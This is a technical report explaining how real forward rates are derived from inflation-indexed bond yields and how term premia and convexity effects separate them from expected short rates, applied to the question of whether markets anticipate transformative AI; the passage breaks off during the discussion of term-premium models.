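# Estimating expected future real interest rates from inflation-indexed and long-dated bonds

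## What is a real forward rate, and how is it calculated?

A real forward rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that today's bond prices imply for a loan over some future period, such as the ten years from 2046 to 2056. Policymakers and investors use these rates to judge where borrowing costs will settle after the current business cycle. Since 2023, some economists have also used long-term real rates as evidence of whether investors expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy.

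Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates would rise if people expected transformative AI, meaning AI that either greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival. People who expect to be far richer or dead have little reason to save now, and with fewer savers, borrowers must pay more. In the simplest version of their model, a growth rate of 1% a year goes with a real interest rate of 2%, and a growth rate of 30% with a real interest rate of 31%. However, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that if AI makes future consumption harder to predict, people may save more as a precaution and so push rates down. This report takes these arguments as premises and focuses on the difficult part, which is measuring the rates.

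Testing the premise requires the real rates that investors expect in particular decades, but a long bond's yield is an average over the bond's whole life. In the forum post from which the paper grew, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed to a US thirty-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and to similarly low rates elsewhere, and inferred that investors saw no high probability of transformative AI over the next thirty to fifty years. Suppose, though, that investors expected real rates of 1.5% for two decades and 6% in the third. Leaving risk aside, a thirty-year bond would yield 3%, the same as if they expected 3% throughout. Telling the two cases apart requires the rate for the third decade on its own.

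### Bonds, yields and real rates

A bond is a promise to pay stated sums on stated dates. Investors trade it after it is issued, so its price changes while the promised payments stay the same. Someone who buys at a lower price gets the same payments for less money, so they earn a higher annual return. This return, called the bond's yield, always moves in the opposite direction to the price.

Most government bonds pay a small sum, the coupon, twice a year and then repay the principal at maturity. This makes the yield on a "thirty-year bond" a blurred object. If the bond has a 3% coupon and trades at face value, the average wait for its payments, weighted by their present value, is only about twenty years. Economists therefore prefer to work with zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity. If P_n is today's price of one dollar payable in n years, the zero-coupon yield y_n satisfies

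P_n = e^(−n·y_n), or equivalently y_n = −ln(P_n)/n.

At a yield of 3.0%, a dollar payable in thirty years costs 40.7 cents today. The formula assumes continuous compounding, so interest earns further interest at every instant instead of once or twice a year. Traders usually quote yields with half-yearly compounding, and a yield quoted that way as 3.00% is 2.98% when compounded continuously. Forward-rate calculations enlarge this small difference, so both yields in a calculation should follow the same convention.

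An ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars, and its yield is a nominal rate. If prices rise by 2.3% a year, a dollar loses about half its purchasing power in thirty years. A real rate measures the return in purchasing power, which is roughly the nominal rate minus inflation.

Inflation-indexed bonds make it possible to observe real yields without forecasting inflation. The US Treasury has sold Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) since 1997, and the British equivalents are index-linked gilts. *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright, 2008) describes how the indexation works. At maturity the Treasury multiplies the principal by the ratio of the consumer price index on that date to the index on the date of issue, and it scales each coupon in the same way. If prices have doubled, a bond with a principal of $100 repays $200. The price index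 comes out with a delay, so the adjustment lags actual prices by about two and a half months. This lag hardly matters over thirty years, but it makes the prices of bonds close to maturity erratic.

According to the Federal Reserve Board's web page *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*, people often treat TIPS yields as real yields because the payments keep their purchasing power. Chow and colleagues rely on them for the same reason. The older method subtracts an inflation forecast from an ordinary bond's yield, and the forecast can be badly off. They note that in September 2023, a simple extrapolation of past US inflation would have put inflation over the coming year at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Subtracting these two forecasts from the same bond yield gives real rates a full percentage point apart.

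The AI argument concerns the real short rate, which is more basic than any bond yield. It is the interest rate on a very short, safe loan minus expected inflation. The expected real short rate for 2050 is the average of the rates investors think possible for that year, weighted by probability. If they give a 90% chance to 2% and a 10% chance to 12%, the expected rate is 3%, even though nobody thinks the rate will actually be 3%. An unlikely but extreme outcome can therefore raise the expected rate noticeably without changing the most likely rate.

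### From two yields to one forward rate

An investor can use two zero-coupon bonds of different maturities to lock in an interest rate for the years between them. *The U.S. Treasury Yield Curve* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright, 2006) derives this forward rate from a trade in ordinary Treasury bonds, and the same trade works with real bonds.

If the 20-year real yield is 2.8% and the 30-year real yield is 3.0%, a dollar of today's purchasing power costs 57.1 cents when payable in 20 years and 40.7 cents when payable in 30. An investor can buy one 30-year bond that pays this dollar and fund it by selling 0.712 of the 20-year bond, which brings in 0.712 × 57.1 = 40.7 cents, so the trade requires no net payment today. The investor then owes 71.2 cents in year 20 and collects a dollar in year 30, which is equivalent to lending 71.2 cents for those ten years at a rate fixed today. The real forward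 rate is the annual rate at which 71.2 cents grows to a dollar over those ten years, or 3.4%.

For any two maturities, m and n years with m the shorter, the same steps give a ratio of prices, P_n/P_m, and taking logarithms turns the ratio into

f = (n·y_n − m·y_m)/(n − m).

In the example, f = (30 × 3.0 − 20 × 2.8)/10 = (90 − 56)/10 = 3.4%. Thirty years at an average of 3.0% gives 90 percentage points of interest. The first twenty years account for 56 of them, which leaves 34 for the last ten years, or 3.4 per year.

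A zero-coupon yield is the average of the forward rates up to its maturity, and the forward rate is the marginal rate for each additional period. If yields rise with maturity, the forward rate must be above the yield to raise the average. For example, a yield of 2.8% at one maturity and 3.0% at a longer one imply a forward rate above 3.0% between them. When the curve slopes upward, long yields therefore understate the rate investors charge for the distant years.

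The formula holds only for zero-coupon yields. Suppose zero-coupon yields rise in a straight line with maturity, passing through the two values in the example. The matching yields on coupon bonds would be about 2.76% and 2.91%, and putting those into the formula would give a forward rate of 3.2%, about 0.2 percentage points too low. This mistake is easy to make because the yields that newspapers and traders quote are almost always for coupon bonds.

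Errors in the inputs matter more still. The 30-year yield enters the calculation multiplied by 30 and divided by 10, so a mistake of 0.1 points in it moves the forward rate by 0.3 points. A mistake of the same size in the 20-year yield moves the forward rate by 0.2 points in the opposite direction. How strongly the formula magnifies errors depends on how far away the period is and how narrow:

| Period of the forward rate | Effect of a 0.1-point rise in the longer yield | Effect of a 0.1-point rise in the shorter yield |
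|---|---|---|
| Years 5 to 10 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Years 10 to 20 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Years 20 to 30 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Years 25 to 30 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Years 29 to 30 | +3.0 | −2.9 |

If both yields are 0.1 percentage points too high, the forward rate is also 0.1 points too high. Larger errors arise when something affects only one maturity, such as a pension fund's demand for the very longest bonds. If the 30-year yield is 0.1 points too high and the 20-year yield is 0.1 points too low, the forward rate for years 20 to 30 is half a percentage point too high. The table also shows that pricing errors matter more when the forward rate covers a shorter period. Tiny errors can swamp an estimate of what investors expect in the single year 2056, so a ten-year window is about as narrow as is sensible at that distance.

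### How the Federal Reserve fits a curve to traded bonds

The calculation so far has taken zero-coupon yields as given, but the Treasury sells coupon bonds at a limited set of maturities. Only 24 indexed bonds were outstanding when Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright wrote their TIPS paper. Economists therefore have to estimate a zero-coupon yield for every maturity from the prices of the available bonds. The standard US estimates use the method that Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright developed at the Federal Reserve.

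Estimating the forward curve starts by treating each coupon bond as a bundle of zero-coupon bonds, one for each payment. For any proposed curve of forward rates, a computer can value each payment and add up the values to predict each bond's price. It then adjusts the curve to minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between predicted and actual prices. Bonds whose payments lie further off get less weight because a small yield error moves their prices more. This weighting makes the method close to minimising the errors in yields.

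To make this work with so few bonds, Gürkaynak and colleagues restrict the curve to a family of shapes that the economist Lars Svensson proposed in 1994, extending an earlier formula by Charles Nelson and Andrew Siegel. The forward rate for the instant n years ahead is

f(n) = β0 + β1·e^(−n/τ1) + β2·(n/τ1)·e^(−n/τ1) + β3·(n/τ2)·e^(−n/τ2).

Six numbers describe the whole curve. It starts at β0 + β1, the rate for the immediate future, and levels off at β0 in the distant future. In between, it can have two humps or dips. β2 and β3 set their size and direction, while τ1 and τ2 set where they fall. Averaging the forward rates from today to year n gives the zero-coupon yield for that maturity.

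The Svensson curve suits the study of expectations because it is too stiff to follow price movements confined to a few bonds. A more flexible curve would match individual prices better, which would help a trader looking for mispriced bonds. In the spring of 2005, traders worried about a shortage of the Treasury note that was cheapest to deliver under a futures contract, and they bid up its price and the prices of securities with similar maturities. A flexible curve would have shown large swings in forward rates about seven years ahead, with no economic news to explain them, but the Svensson curve smoothed them out. It also smooths out seasonal differences in TIPS yields. Bonds maturing in April tend to yield more than those maturing in January, because consumer prices follow a seasonal pattern and the Treasury links TIPS to an index that isn't seasonally adjusted.

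Typical fitting errors in TIPS yields are only a few basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), even at maturities of two to five and twenty to thirty years, where they are largest. An error of three basis points in the thirty-year yield would still become an error of nine in the forward rate for years 20 to 30.

The published TIPS data give yields for every whole number of years from 2 to 20. Before 2005 they start at 5 years, because there were not always enough shorter bonds to estimate from. The Federal Reserve Board provides yields for each trading day since January 1999 and normally adds new ones weekly. It describes the series as a staff research product that it may revise without notice. In July 2022 it re-estimated the series, which changed several months of past values, so anyone repeating an old calculation can expect small differences.

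The 20-year limit matters for the AI question because the most distant full decade that the published yields cover is years 10 to 20, currently about 2036 to 2046. Chow and colleagues use the 10-, 15- and 20-year yields from this source. For Britain, they use the Bank of England's fitted curve, which has covered maturities up to 25 years since 1998. The published yields don't cover the US rate for years 20 to 30 in the worked example. To get it, one can either calculate a 30-year yield by putting the Federal Reserve's six published parameters into the formula, or use the prices of individual 30-year TIPS and strip out the coupons.

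### Why the far end depends on the assumed shape

Both methods are less reliable at the longest maturities, where there are few bonds and the formula fills the gaps between them. The two yields in the example fix the average forward rate between years 20 and 30 at 3.4%, but not its path within that decade. The rate could stay at 3.4%, climb steadily from 3.2% to 3.6%, or climb from 3.2% to 3.6% by year 25 and then fall back to 3.2%. All three paths are consistent with both yields, but their rates at year 30 differ by up to 0.4 percentage points, and they point in different directions after that. Which path appears in the estimates depends on the bonds that mature between years 20 and 30 or, if there are none, on the family of curves the statistician chose.

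Gürkaynak and colleagues report in their paper on ordinary Treasuries that the six parameters sometimes jump from one day to the next while bond prices barely move, because different combinations of parameters produce nearly the same yields. Changing a single bond price can noticeably shift the fitted curve, especially the forward rates. On 9 May 2006, their estimate of β0, the level at which nominal forward rates eventually settle, was zero. This reflected forward rates that were still sloping downward at the longest maturity, with no perpetual Treasury bonds to show where the slope ended, rather than an expectation of free borrowing in the far future. It did not affect the fit over the maturities that did trade. Gürkaynak and colleagues strongly advise against calculating yields beyond the longest bonds outstanding, and this applies to estimating expectations for the 2060s from a curve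 fitted to thirty-year bonds.

On 1 June 2005, the fitted TIPS forward rates rose with maturity at first and then fell sharply at the long end. Gürkaynak and colleagues think this decline most likely reflects a mathematical effect of uncertainty on long bond prices, rather than an expectation that rates would fall. If so, a reader who treated each forward rate as an expected short rate would have wrongly concluded that investors expected real rates to be falling a couple of decades later.

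So even a perfectly measured forward rate is the price of a future loan, and only under special conditions does it equal the short rate that investors expect. The problem arises at nearer horizons too. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study r-star, the real short rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, which they measure as the average expected five to ten years ahead. They regard the real forward rate for those same years as no more than a first approximation to it. The following can separate a real forward rate from the expected real short rate for the same period:

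- a term premium, the compensation investors want for the risk that rates change;
- the convexity effect, by which uncertainty about future rates pulls long yields down;
- a liquidity premium, the extra yield on a bond that is harder to sell;
- a convenience yield, which investors give up because a bond is unusually safe or useful as collateral;
- default risk, if investors doubt that the government will pay in full;
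- details of the indexed contract, such as the lag in the inflation adjustment and the protection against deflation;
- errors in the fitted curve, which the forward-rate formula magnifies;
- where only ordinary bonds exist, errors in estimating expected inflation and the inflation risk premium, the compensation for uncertainty about inflation.

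## Why does a forward rate differ from the expected short rate?

Even with perfect data and bonds that were all equally safe and easy to sell, the term premium and the convexity effect would still make a real forward rate differ from the expected short rate. The convexity effect is usually small when investors expect rates to stay within about a percentage point of normal. It becomes large when they see a small chance of extremely high rates, as in the AI argument.

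### The expectations hypothesis

According to the expectations hypothesis, forward rates equal expected short rates. An investor who wants to lend from year 20 to year 30 can lock in the forward rate today, or wait and lend at the short rates available then. If investors cared only about the average rate they earned, and the forward rate were higher than the expected short rate, they would lock in the forward rate, and their lending would push it down until the two were equal.

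A weaker version of the expectations hypothesis allows a gap between the forward rate and the expected short rate, as long as the gap never changes. The forward rate would then be a biased estimate of the expected short rate, but if it rose by half a percentage point, the short rate investors expected would have risen by the same amount.

Pflueger and Viceira (2010), in *Return Predictability in the Treasury Market*, tested the weaker version on indexed bonds, using US ten-year and British twenty-year yields in a sample that later revisions extended to 2014. If the gap were constant, nothing investors know in advance could predict how much better long indexed bonds will do than short-term lending. The difference between long and short real yields did predict it, even after an adjustment for poor liquidity. However, the sample covers only about fifteen years, and because neither government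 issues indexed bills, Pflueger and Viceira had to construct the real short rate from a forecast of what ordinary three-month bills would earn after inflation. Of the earlier British studies they review, one failed to reject the hypothesis at short horizons and another found predictable returns at long ones. Still, the evidence is against treating the gap as constant.

### From the price of a bond to the decomposition

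To price a real bond, imagine every way the world might look when it matures, and ask how much consumption an investor would give up today for one extra unit in each of those futures. Economists call this value the stochastic discount factor, M. It is high for futures in which people are poor, because an extra unit then matters a great deal, and low for futures in which they are rich. A real zero-coupon bond pays one unit in all of them. Its price is therefore the average of M, weighted by probability, and Andrews and Farboodi start from the same equation:

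P_n = E[M_n].

M contains both ordinary interest and an adjustment for risk. Let R_n be the sum of the real short rates along one possible path from today to year n. A dollar that someone lends again and again at those rates grows to e^(R_n), so discounting at the short rate alone would value a unit in year n at e^(−R_n). The rest of M is a risk weight, Z_n:

M_n = e^(−R_n) · Z_n.

The weight averages one across all futures. It is above one in bad times and below one in good times. If R_n and the logarithm of Z_n are jointly normal, the average works out exactly, and taking logarithms gives the yield:

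n·y_n = E[R_n] + Cov(R_n, ln Z_n) − ½·Var(R_n).

Working this out for years m and n, subtracting one from the other and dividing by n − m turns yields into a forward rate, as before. Each term on the right becomes a part of that rate:

**forward rate = expected short rate + term premium − convexity effect.**

The covariance becomes the term premium, which is positive if real rates tend to be high in bad times. The variance becomes the convexity effect, which always lowers the forward rate when it comes from this kind of uncertainty. When the distribution isn't normal, the identity still holds if we define the convexity effect as the gap between the forward rate and the expected short rate that would remain if every future had a risk weight of one, and the term premium as the rest of the gap.

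The convexity effect exists because a fall in rates raises a bond's price by more than an equal rise in rates lowers it. At a constant real rate of 2%, a dollar payable in thirty years costs 54.9 cents. The price rises by 19 cents if the rate drops to 1%, but falls by only 14 cents if the rate rises to 3%. An investor facing an even chance of each therefore expects to gain from the uncertainty, and will accept a yield slightly below 2% to hold the bond.

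The size of the convexity effect depends on how far rates might move and how long the moves last. Suppose investors will learn tomorrow what real rate will hold for the next thirty years, and their forecast of it has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The convexity effect lowers the forward rate for years 20 to 30 by 0.25 points. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the effect to one point. If investors already knew the rates for the first twenty years and were uncertain by one point only about the last ten, the effect would be 0.05 points.

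Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting the distant future*, estimated both corrections from about a century of British and American interest rates ending in 2012. In their model, the real short rate gets random shocks but is always drawn back towards a mean m. The yield on an extremely long bond then settles at

m + q·k/α − k²/(2α²),

where k is the size of the shocks, α the speed at which the rate returns to its mean, and q the extra return that investors demand per unit of risk. Putting their estimates into the formula gives these sizes, in percentage points:

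| | Mean real short rate | Term premium | Convexity effect | Very long real yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | +1.8 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | 0.8 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 1.7 |

The British parts don't quite add up because of rounding. The premium is probably too large for an indexed bond because it also includes compensation for inflation risk. Farmer and colleagues had only ordinary bonds, from which they subtracted the inflation that later occurred. The estimates are also imprecise. The 5th to 95th percentile range for the British price of risk is −0.04 to 0.34, so it is unclear whether the British premium is even positive.

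The convexity effect in the table depends heavily on how long shocks last. In this model, American shocks lose half their force in about a year. If they faded four times more slowly, with the overall spread of rates unchanged, the convexity effect would be 1.6 points instead of 0.4. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (Geanakoplos 2013), an earlier study of fourteen countries, used the same kind of model to prove that the long-run rate is always below the mean short rate, and found a negative long-run rate in five of the countries. The 2023 results are above the mean because they add a risk premium.

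### Is the real term premium positive or negative?

A long real bond loses value when real rates rise. If rates tend to rise in bad times, the bond loses value when its owner is short of money, so investors demand a higher yield and the premium is positive. If rates tend to fall in bad times, the bond gains value then and works as insurance, so investors accept a lower yield and the premium is negative.

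In theory, the premium can be negative or positive. In the long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, bad times bring news that growth will be slow for years. People save more in response, so real rates fall and long real bonds gain value, which makes the premium negative. In habit models, such as Jessica Wachter's, people grow used to a standard of living. When a recession brings their consumption close to that standard, they try to borrow to keep up their spending. Real rates then rise and long real bonds lose value, which makes the premium positive.

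The evidence doesn't settle whether the premium for real-rate risk is positive or negative. Pflueger and Viceira found that it could be either in both countries. Farmer and colleagues estimated a positive price of risk, but in their data the British ten-year real rate was below the three-month rate slightly more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with a premium that is always large and positive. Term premia also depend on who needs long bonds. *Term premia* (2018), a review from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how insurers and pension funds buy long bonds to hedge their long-dated promises, and how strong demand for particular maturities affects the premium. This demand can lower the premium whether or not the bonds do well in recessions.

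If AI raises growth, there is more reason to expect a zero or negative premium. Real rates would be high in the futures where people are rich, so a long real bond would lose value when an extra dollar matters least and hold its value if AI disappoints. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, analyse a simple case in which people are about to learn the return that capital will earn permanently. If utility is logarithmic, as in the calculation by Chow and colleagues that pairs 30% growth with a 31% real rate, a higher return makes people want to save more but also makes them feel richer, and these effects on current spending cancel out. Each scenario is then weighted by its probability alone, and the premium is zero. If people are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, the effect of feeling richer is larger.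 They spend more as soon as they learn that returns will be high, so an extra dollar is worth less to them and the premium is negative.

The premium could change sign if holders of government bonds lose from AI, for instance because it replaces their work, while real rates rise. But a zero premium is a sensible starting assumption, and it isolates the convexity effect.

### A 20% chance of very high rates

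Suppose investors think there is an 80% chance that real rates will average 2% in years 10 to 30, and a 20% chance that AI will raise that average to 15%. The expected rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6%.

To find the forward rate, one has to average prices rather than rates. At the start of year 10, a dollar payable in year 30 will be worth e^(−0.4), or 67.0 cents, if rates are 2%, and e^(−3), or 5.0 cents, if they are 15%. The average is

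0.8 × 67.0 + 0.2 × 5.0 = 54.6 cents,

and the rate at which 54.6 cents grows to a dollar over twenty years is −ln(0.546)/20, or about 3.0%. The convexity effect has removed 1.6 points. Someone who read the forward rate as an expected short rate would conclude that investors expected rates only one point above normal, when in fact they expected rates 2.6 points above normal.

Making the AI scenario more extreme hardly helps:

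| Real rate if AI arrives | Expected short rate | Forward rate | Convexity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.7 |
| 15% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 1.6 |
| 31% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 4.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.1% | No limit |

Between the 15% row and the 31% row, the expected short rate rises by more than three points, but the forward rate rises by less than a tenth of a point. This is because nearly all of the bond's value already comes from the ordinary future. The AI future contributes only one cent of the 54.6, so losing that contribution entirely would lower the bond's value by just one cent.

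Buying the bond at 3.0% may seem odd, because an investor could instead wait until year 10 and then keep lending at the short rate. Each dollar would become $1.49 by year 30 in the ordinary future and $20.09 with AI, for an average of $5.21, equivalent to 8.3% a year. The same beliefs therefore seem to justify 3.0% if one averages present values and 8.3% if one averages future values.

Economists call this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, after the two people who argued for opposite answers and later resolved it together. The $20.09 arrives only in the future where people are already rich and care little about an extra dollar. Once each payoff is weighted by how much people value it, both calculations give the same rate. That rate behaves like Weitzman's, which averages present values, and equals it when utility is logarithmic. In the example, it is 3.0%.

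A similar effect appears when investors are sure AI will arrive but don't know how much growth it will bring. In a simplified model by Andrews and Farboodi, if uncertainty about AI's effect on annual growth has a standard deviation of σ, the forward rate for the h years after the effect begins falls by γ²·h·σ²/2, where γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 2, σ = 1 percentage point and h = 20, the reduction is 0.4 percentage points. It grows with h because a mistake about the growth rate compounds for longer.

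### The ceiling on what AI can add

The bottom row of the table is a case of a general limit. Let f be the forward rate for a window of h years, and f₀ the rate that would hold if AI were impossible. With probability p, AI arrives during the window. Let D be the value, at the start of the window, of one unit of consumption at its end. If AI doesn't arrive, D averages e^(−h·f₀). If it does, D may be tiny, but it can't be negative, because nobody would pay to avoid receiving an extra unit. So

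e^(−h·f) = (1 − p)·e^(−h·f₀) + p·E[D | AI] ≥ (1 − p)·e^(−h·f₀).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −h gives

**f − f₀ ≤ −ln(1 − p)/h.**

For p = 20% and h = 20, the ceiling is 0.223/20, or 1.1 percentage points. With the same h, it is 3.5 points for p = 50% and 11.5 points for p = 90%. The formula doesn't include the growth rate after AI arrives. It also doesn't include risk aversion, because D already reflects the weight investors give to each future. A large positive term premium on AI risk could bring the forward rate closer to the ceiling but not above it.

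Extinction reaches the ceiling exactly, because a bond is worthless to people who won't be alive to collect. Andrews and Farboodi note that the same is true if AI makes everyone so rich that extra consumption has no value. In their model, an annual probability δ of either outcome adds −ln(1 − δ) to the forward rate, which is the same ceiling expressed per year.

The prospect of fast growth usually raises the yield by less than this limit, because if AI arrives late in the window, high rates have little time to reduce the bond's value. Hubalek, Klein and Teichmann, in *A general proof of the Dybvig-Ingersoll-Ross-Theorem*, give an example that shows the size of the gap. The short rate jumps up by a fixed amount at random times, with a constant chance λ per year. However large the jumps, no yield exceeds today's short rate by more than λ. A 20% chance of at least one jump in twenty years means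 a λ of about 1.1% a year, so the limit is again 1.1 points. But with jumps of 13 points, as in the two-scenario example, the formula implies that the twenty-year yield rises by only 0.7 points.

The ceiling rests on two assumptions, and both could fail. One is that the prospect of AI leaves rates unchanged in futures where AI doesn't arrive. If companies borrow heavily to build data centres before anyone knows whether the investment will pay off, real rates could be higher in every future, including those in which AI disappoints. This would raise f₀, and the ceiling would apply only to the further rise above that higher level.

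The other assumption is that AI can't arrive before the window opens. If it can, rates may already be high when the window opens, and the forward rate may rise by more than the formula's limit. A safe limit then uses the probability that AI arrives at any time before the window closes, provided early arrival doesn't make the shorter bond more valuable. With a 10% chance of arrival before the window and a 20% chance during it if AI hasn't come by then, the total probability is 28% and the limit is 1.6 points instead of 1.1. If early arrival means extinction, though, it reduces both bonds' prices in the same proportion, so the limit depends only on the 20% chance.

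### Why low rates dominate at long maturities

In the two-scenario example, the expected short rate stays at 4.6% throughout, but the forward rate falls from 4.6% at year 10 to 2.8% at year 20 and 2.2% at year 30. The forward rate for years 20 to 30 as a whole is 2.5%. A forward curve can therefore slope steeply downwards while expected short rates are flat. Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright suspected that this sort of effect was the reason the far end of the TIPS curve sloped downwards in June 2005.

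Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, explains the pattern. He wanted to know how to value the benefits of climate policy centuries from now, when an unforeseen technology might have sped up growth enormously or progress might have disappointed everyone. His forward rate at time t is a weighted average of the rates in the different scenarios, where scenario j has the weight

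w_j(t) = p_j·a_j(t) / Σ p_i·a_i(t).

Here p_j is the scenario's probability and a_j(t) is the value today of a dollar at time t if that scenario comes true. High rates shrink a_j quickly, so a high-rate scenario loses weight as t grows. In the AI example, the 15% scenario has a weight of 20% at year 10, 6% at year 20 and 2% at year 30. As t grows further, the weight on the lowest-rate scenario approaches 100% and the forward rate approaches 2%. This happens because distant bonds have almost no value in the futures where AI arrives, not because investors have become less confident that it will.

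Weitzman's result depends on high or low rates persisting. If every scenario eventually returned to the same average rate, very long forward rates wouldn't fall all the way to the rate in the lowest scenario. Weitzman notes, however, that the result still holds approximately for centuries if the return is slow enough. A burst of AI growth that lasted ten years and then faded would therefore distort very long forward rates less than a permanent acceleration would.

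Philip Dybvig, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross had reached a closely related result about bond markets in 1996. They argued that the limit forward rates approach as maturity lengthens can never fall over time, because if it could, traders could make a riskless profit. The intuition is much like Weitzman's. If there is any chance that very long rates will be lower tomorrow, an extremely long bond will be worth far more in that event than in any other, so today's price must already reflect the lower rate. Hubalek and colleagues found that the original proof relied on an unstated assumption, and proved the theorem without it for any market where the limit exists and riskless profits are impossible.

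Yields on thirty-year bonds often fall, since thirty years is far from the infinite-maturity limit. *On the Dybvig-Ingersoll-Ross Theorem* (2009) gives a version in which the most a long rate can fall between today and a later date shrinks in proportion to one over the maturity. The ceiling on AI's contribution to the forward rate contains the same factor, 1/h, where h is the length of the window. For a given probability of arrival, doubling the window therefore halves the ceiling.

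## How do term-premium models separate expected short rates from premia?

Bond prices give a forward rate, but they don't show how much of it is the expected short rate and how much is term premium. Economists separate the two with term-structure models, which describe yields at all maturities together and contain two equations for how interest rates move. The forecasting equation describes how rates actually tend to move. The pricing equation describes how they would have to move to justify today's bond prices if investors didn't care about risk. The pricing equation gives the forward rate, the forecasting equation gives the expected short rate, and the difference is the term premium.

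The split is only as reliable as the forecasting equation, which bond yields alone identify poorly. Much of the difference between the main models is in how they handle this problem. Their standard outputs extend no more than about ten years ahead.

### The equations

The main models for estimating expected real short rates are affine Gaussian models. "Affine" means every yield is a constant plus multiples of a few underlying variables, called factors. "Gaussian" means the shocks to these factors follow a normal distribution.

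Term-premium models can describe the yield curve with a few factors because yields at different maturities move together. Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch (2010), in *Inflation Expectations and Risk Premiums in an Arbitrage-Free Model*, examined weekly yields from 1995 to 2008 on ordinary Treasury bonds of eight maturities. One factor, called level, moves all yields in the same direction and accounted for 94% of the variation. Adding slope, which tilts the curve, and curvature, which bends it, brought the total to 99.9%.

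Abrahams, Adrian and colleagues (2012), in *Decomposing Real and Nominal Yield Curves*, set out the model in a form that is easy to follow. With a single factor X, the short rate is

r_t = δ0 + δ1·X_t,

and the forecasting equation is

X_{t+1} = μ + φ·(X_t − μ) + σ·ε_{t+1}.

The factor returns towards its mean μ, and φ is the share of any gap that remains after each period. The shock ε has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. With several factors, the same letters stand for vectors and matrices.

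The model also needs the stochastic discount factor from the previous section, now for a single period:

M_{t+1} = exp(−r_t − ½·λ_t² − λ_t·ε_{t+1}), where λ_t = (λ0 + λ1·X_t)/σ.

Everything after −r_t is the logarithm of the risk weight. The price of risk, λ_t, can change with the factor, so the term premium can change over time.

Multiplying the probabilities of a normal shock by this risk weight produces another normal distribution with the same spread but a mean of −λ_t instead of zero. Pricing a bond with risk weights therefore gives the same answer as ignoring risk in an imaginary world where the factor follows the pricing equation

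X_{t+1} = μ̃ + φ̃·X_t + σ·ε_{t+1}, where μ̃ = (1 − φ)·μ − λ0 and φ̃ = φ − λ1.

Bond prices follow one maturity at a time. A bond with n years left will be a bond with n − 1 years left next year, so its price today is its average price next year under the pricing equation, discounted at today's short rate. Suppose the logarithm of the shorter bond's price is A_{n−1} + B_{n−1}·X. The average of e^z, for a normal variable z, is e raised to the mean plus half the variance, so the longer bond's log price is A_n + B_n·X, with

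A_n = A_{n−1} + B_{n−1}·μ̃ + ½·B_{n−1}²·σ² − δ0,

B_n = B_{n−1}·φ̃ − δ1.

The recursion starts at A_0 = B_0 = 0 because a bond at maturity is worth one unit. Since one equation prices every maturity, no combination of bonds offers a riskless profit. The σ² term captures the convexity effect. Most of the trouble with these models arises because the real-world mean μ and persistence φ enter the recursion only through μ̃ and φ̃.

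### A one-factor example

In a simple example with annual periods, the real short rate is the only factor, so δ0 = 0 and δ1 = 1. Today's real short rate is 2%, its mean is 1%, φ is 0.8 and σ is one percentage point. The forecast for next year is 1% + 0.8 × (2% − 1%) = 1.8%.

Suppose λ0 is −0.1 percentage points and λ1 is −0.1. The pricing equation then has μ̃ = 0.3 points and φ̃ = 0.9, which puts next year's rate at 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1%. Investors dislike the risk of rising rates, so they price bonds as if next year's rate would be 0.3 points higher than they expect.

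For a one-year bond, A_1 = 0 and B_1 = −1. One step of the recursion gives

B_2 = −1 × 0.9 − 1 = −1.9,

A_2 = −0.003 + ½ × 0.0001 = −0.00295.

The log price of a two-year bond is −0.00295 − 1.9 × 0.02 = −0.04095, so it costs 96.0 cents and yields 2.05%. The forward rate for the second year is 4.095 − 2.000 = 2.095%, which is the 2.1% from the pricing equation minus a tiny convexity effect. Buying the two-year bond and selling it after a year earns about 0.3 percentage points more, on average, than lending at the short rate.

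Repeating the step gives a five-year yield of 2.16%, a ten-year yield of 2.27% and a forward rate of 2.38% for years 5 to 10. In the forecasting equation, the short rate starts one point above its mean and closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year, so it averages 1.22% over years 5 to 10. Researchers usually report the difference, 1.16 points, as the term premium. Because they subtract the expected short rate from the forward rate or yield, their premium is already net of the convexity effect.

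Now keep the pricing equation, and with it every bond price, and change only the forecasting equation:

| Forecasting equation | Forward rate, years 5–10 | Expected short rate, years 5–10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1%, φ = 0.8 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Mean 1%, φ = 0.95 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.7 |
| Mean 2%, φ = 0.8 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 |

All three rows fit today's bond prices perfectly, because each forecasting equation can be paired with a price of risk (λ0 and λ1) that gives the same μ̃ and φ̃. Distinguishing between them therefore requires data on how rates behave over time, not just more bonds from a single day's yield curve.

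### Why the forecasting equation is hard to estimate

Interest rates move slowly, so even decades of data contain few independent observations of their long-run mean. If the short rate followed the forecasting equation in the first row of the table, its average over twenty years would estimate that mean with a standard error of about one percentage point. Using daily instead of annual data would hardly help, because the precision depends on how many times the rate has moved away from its mean and returned.

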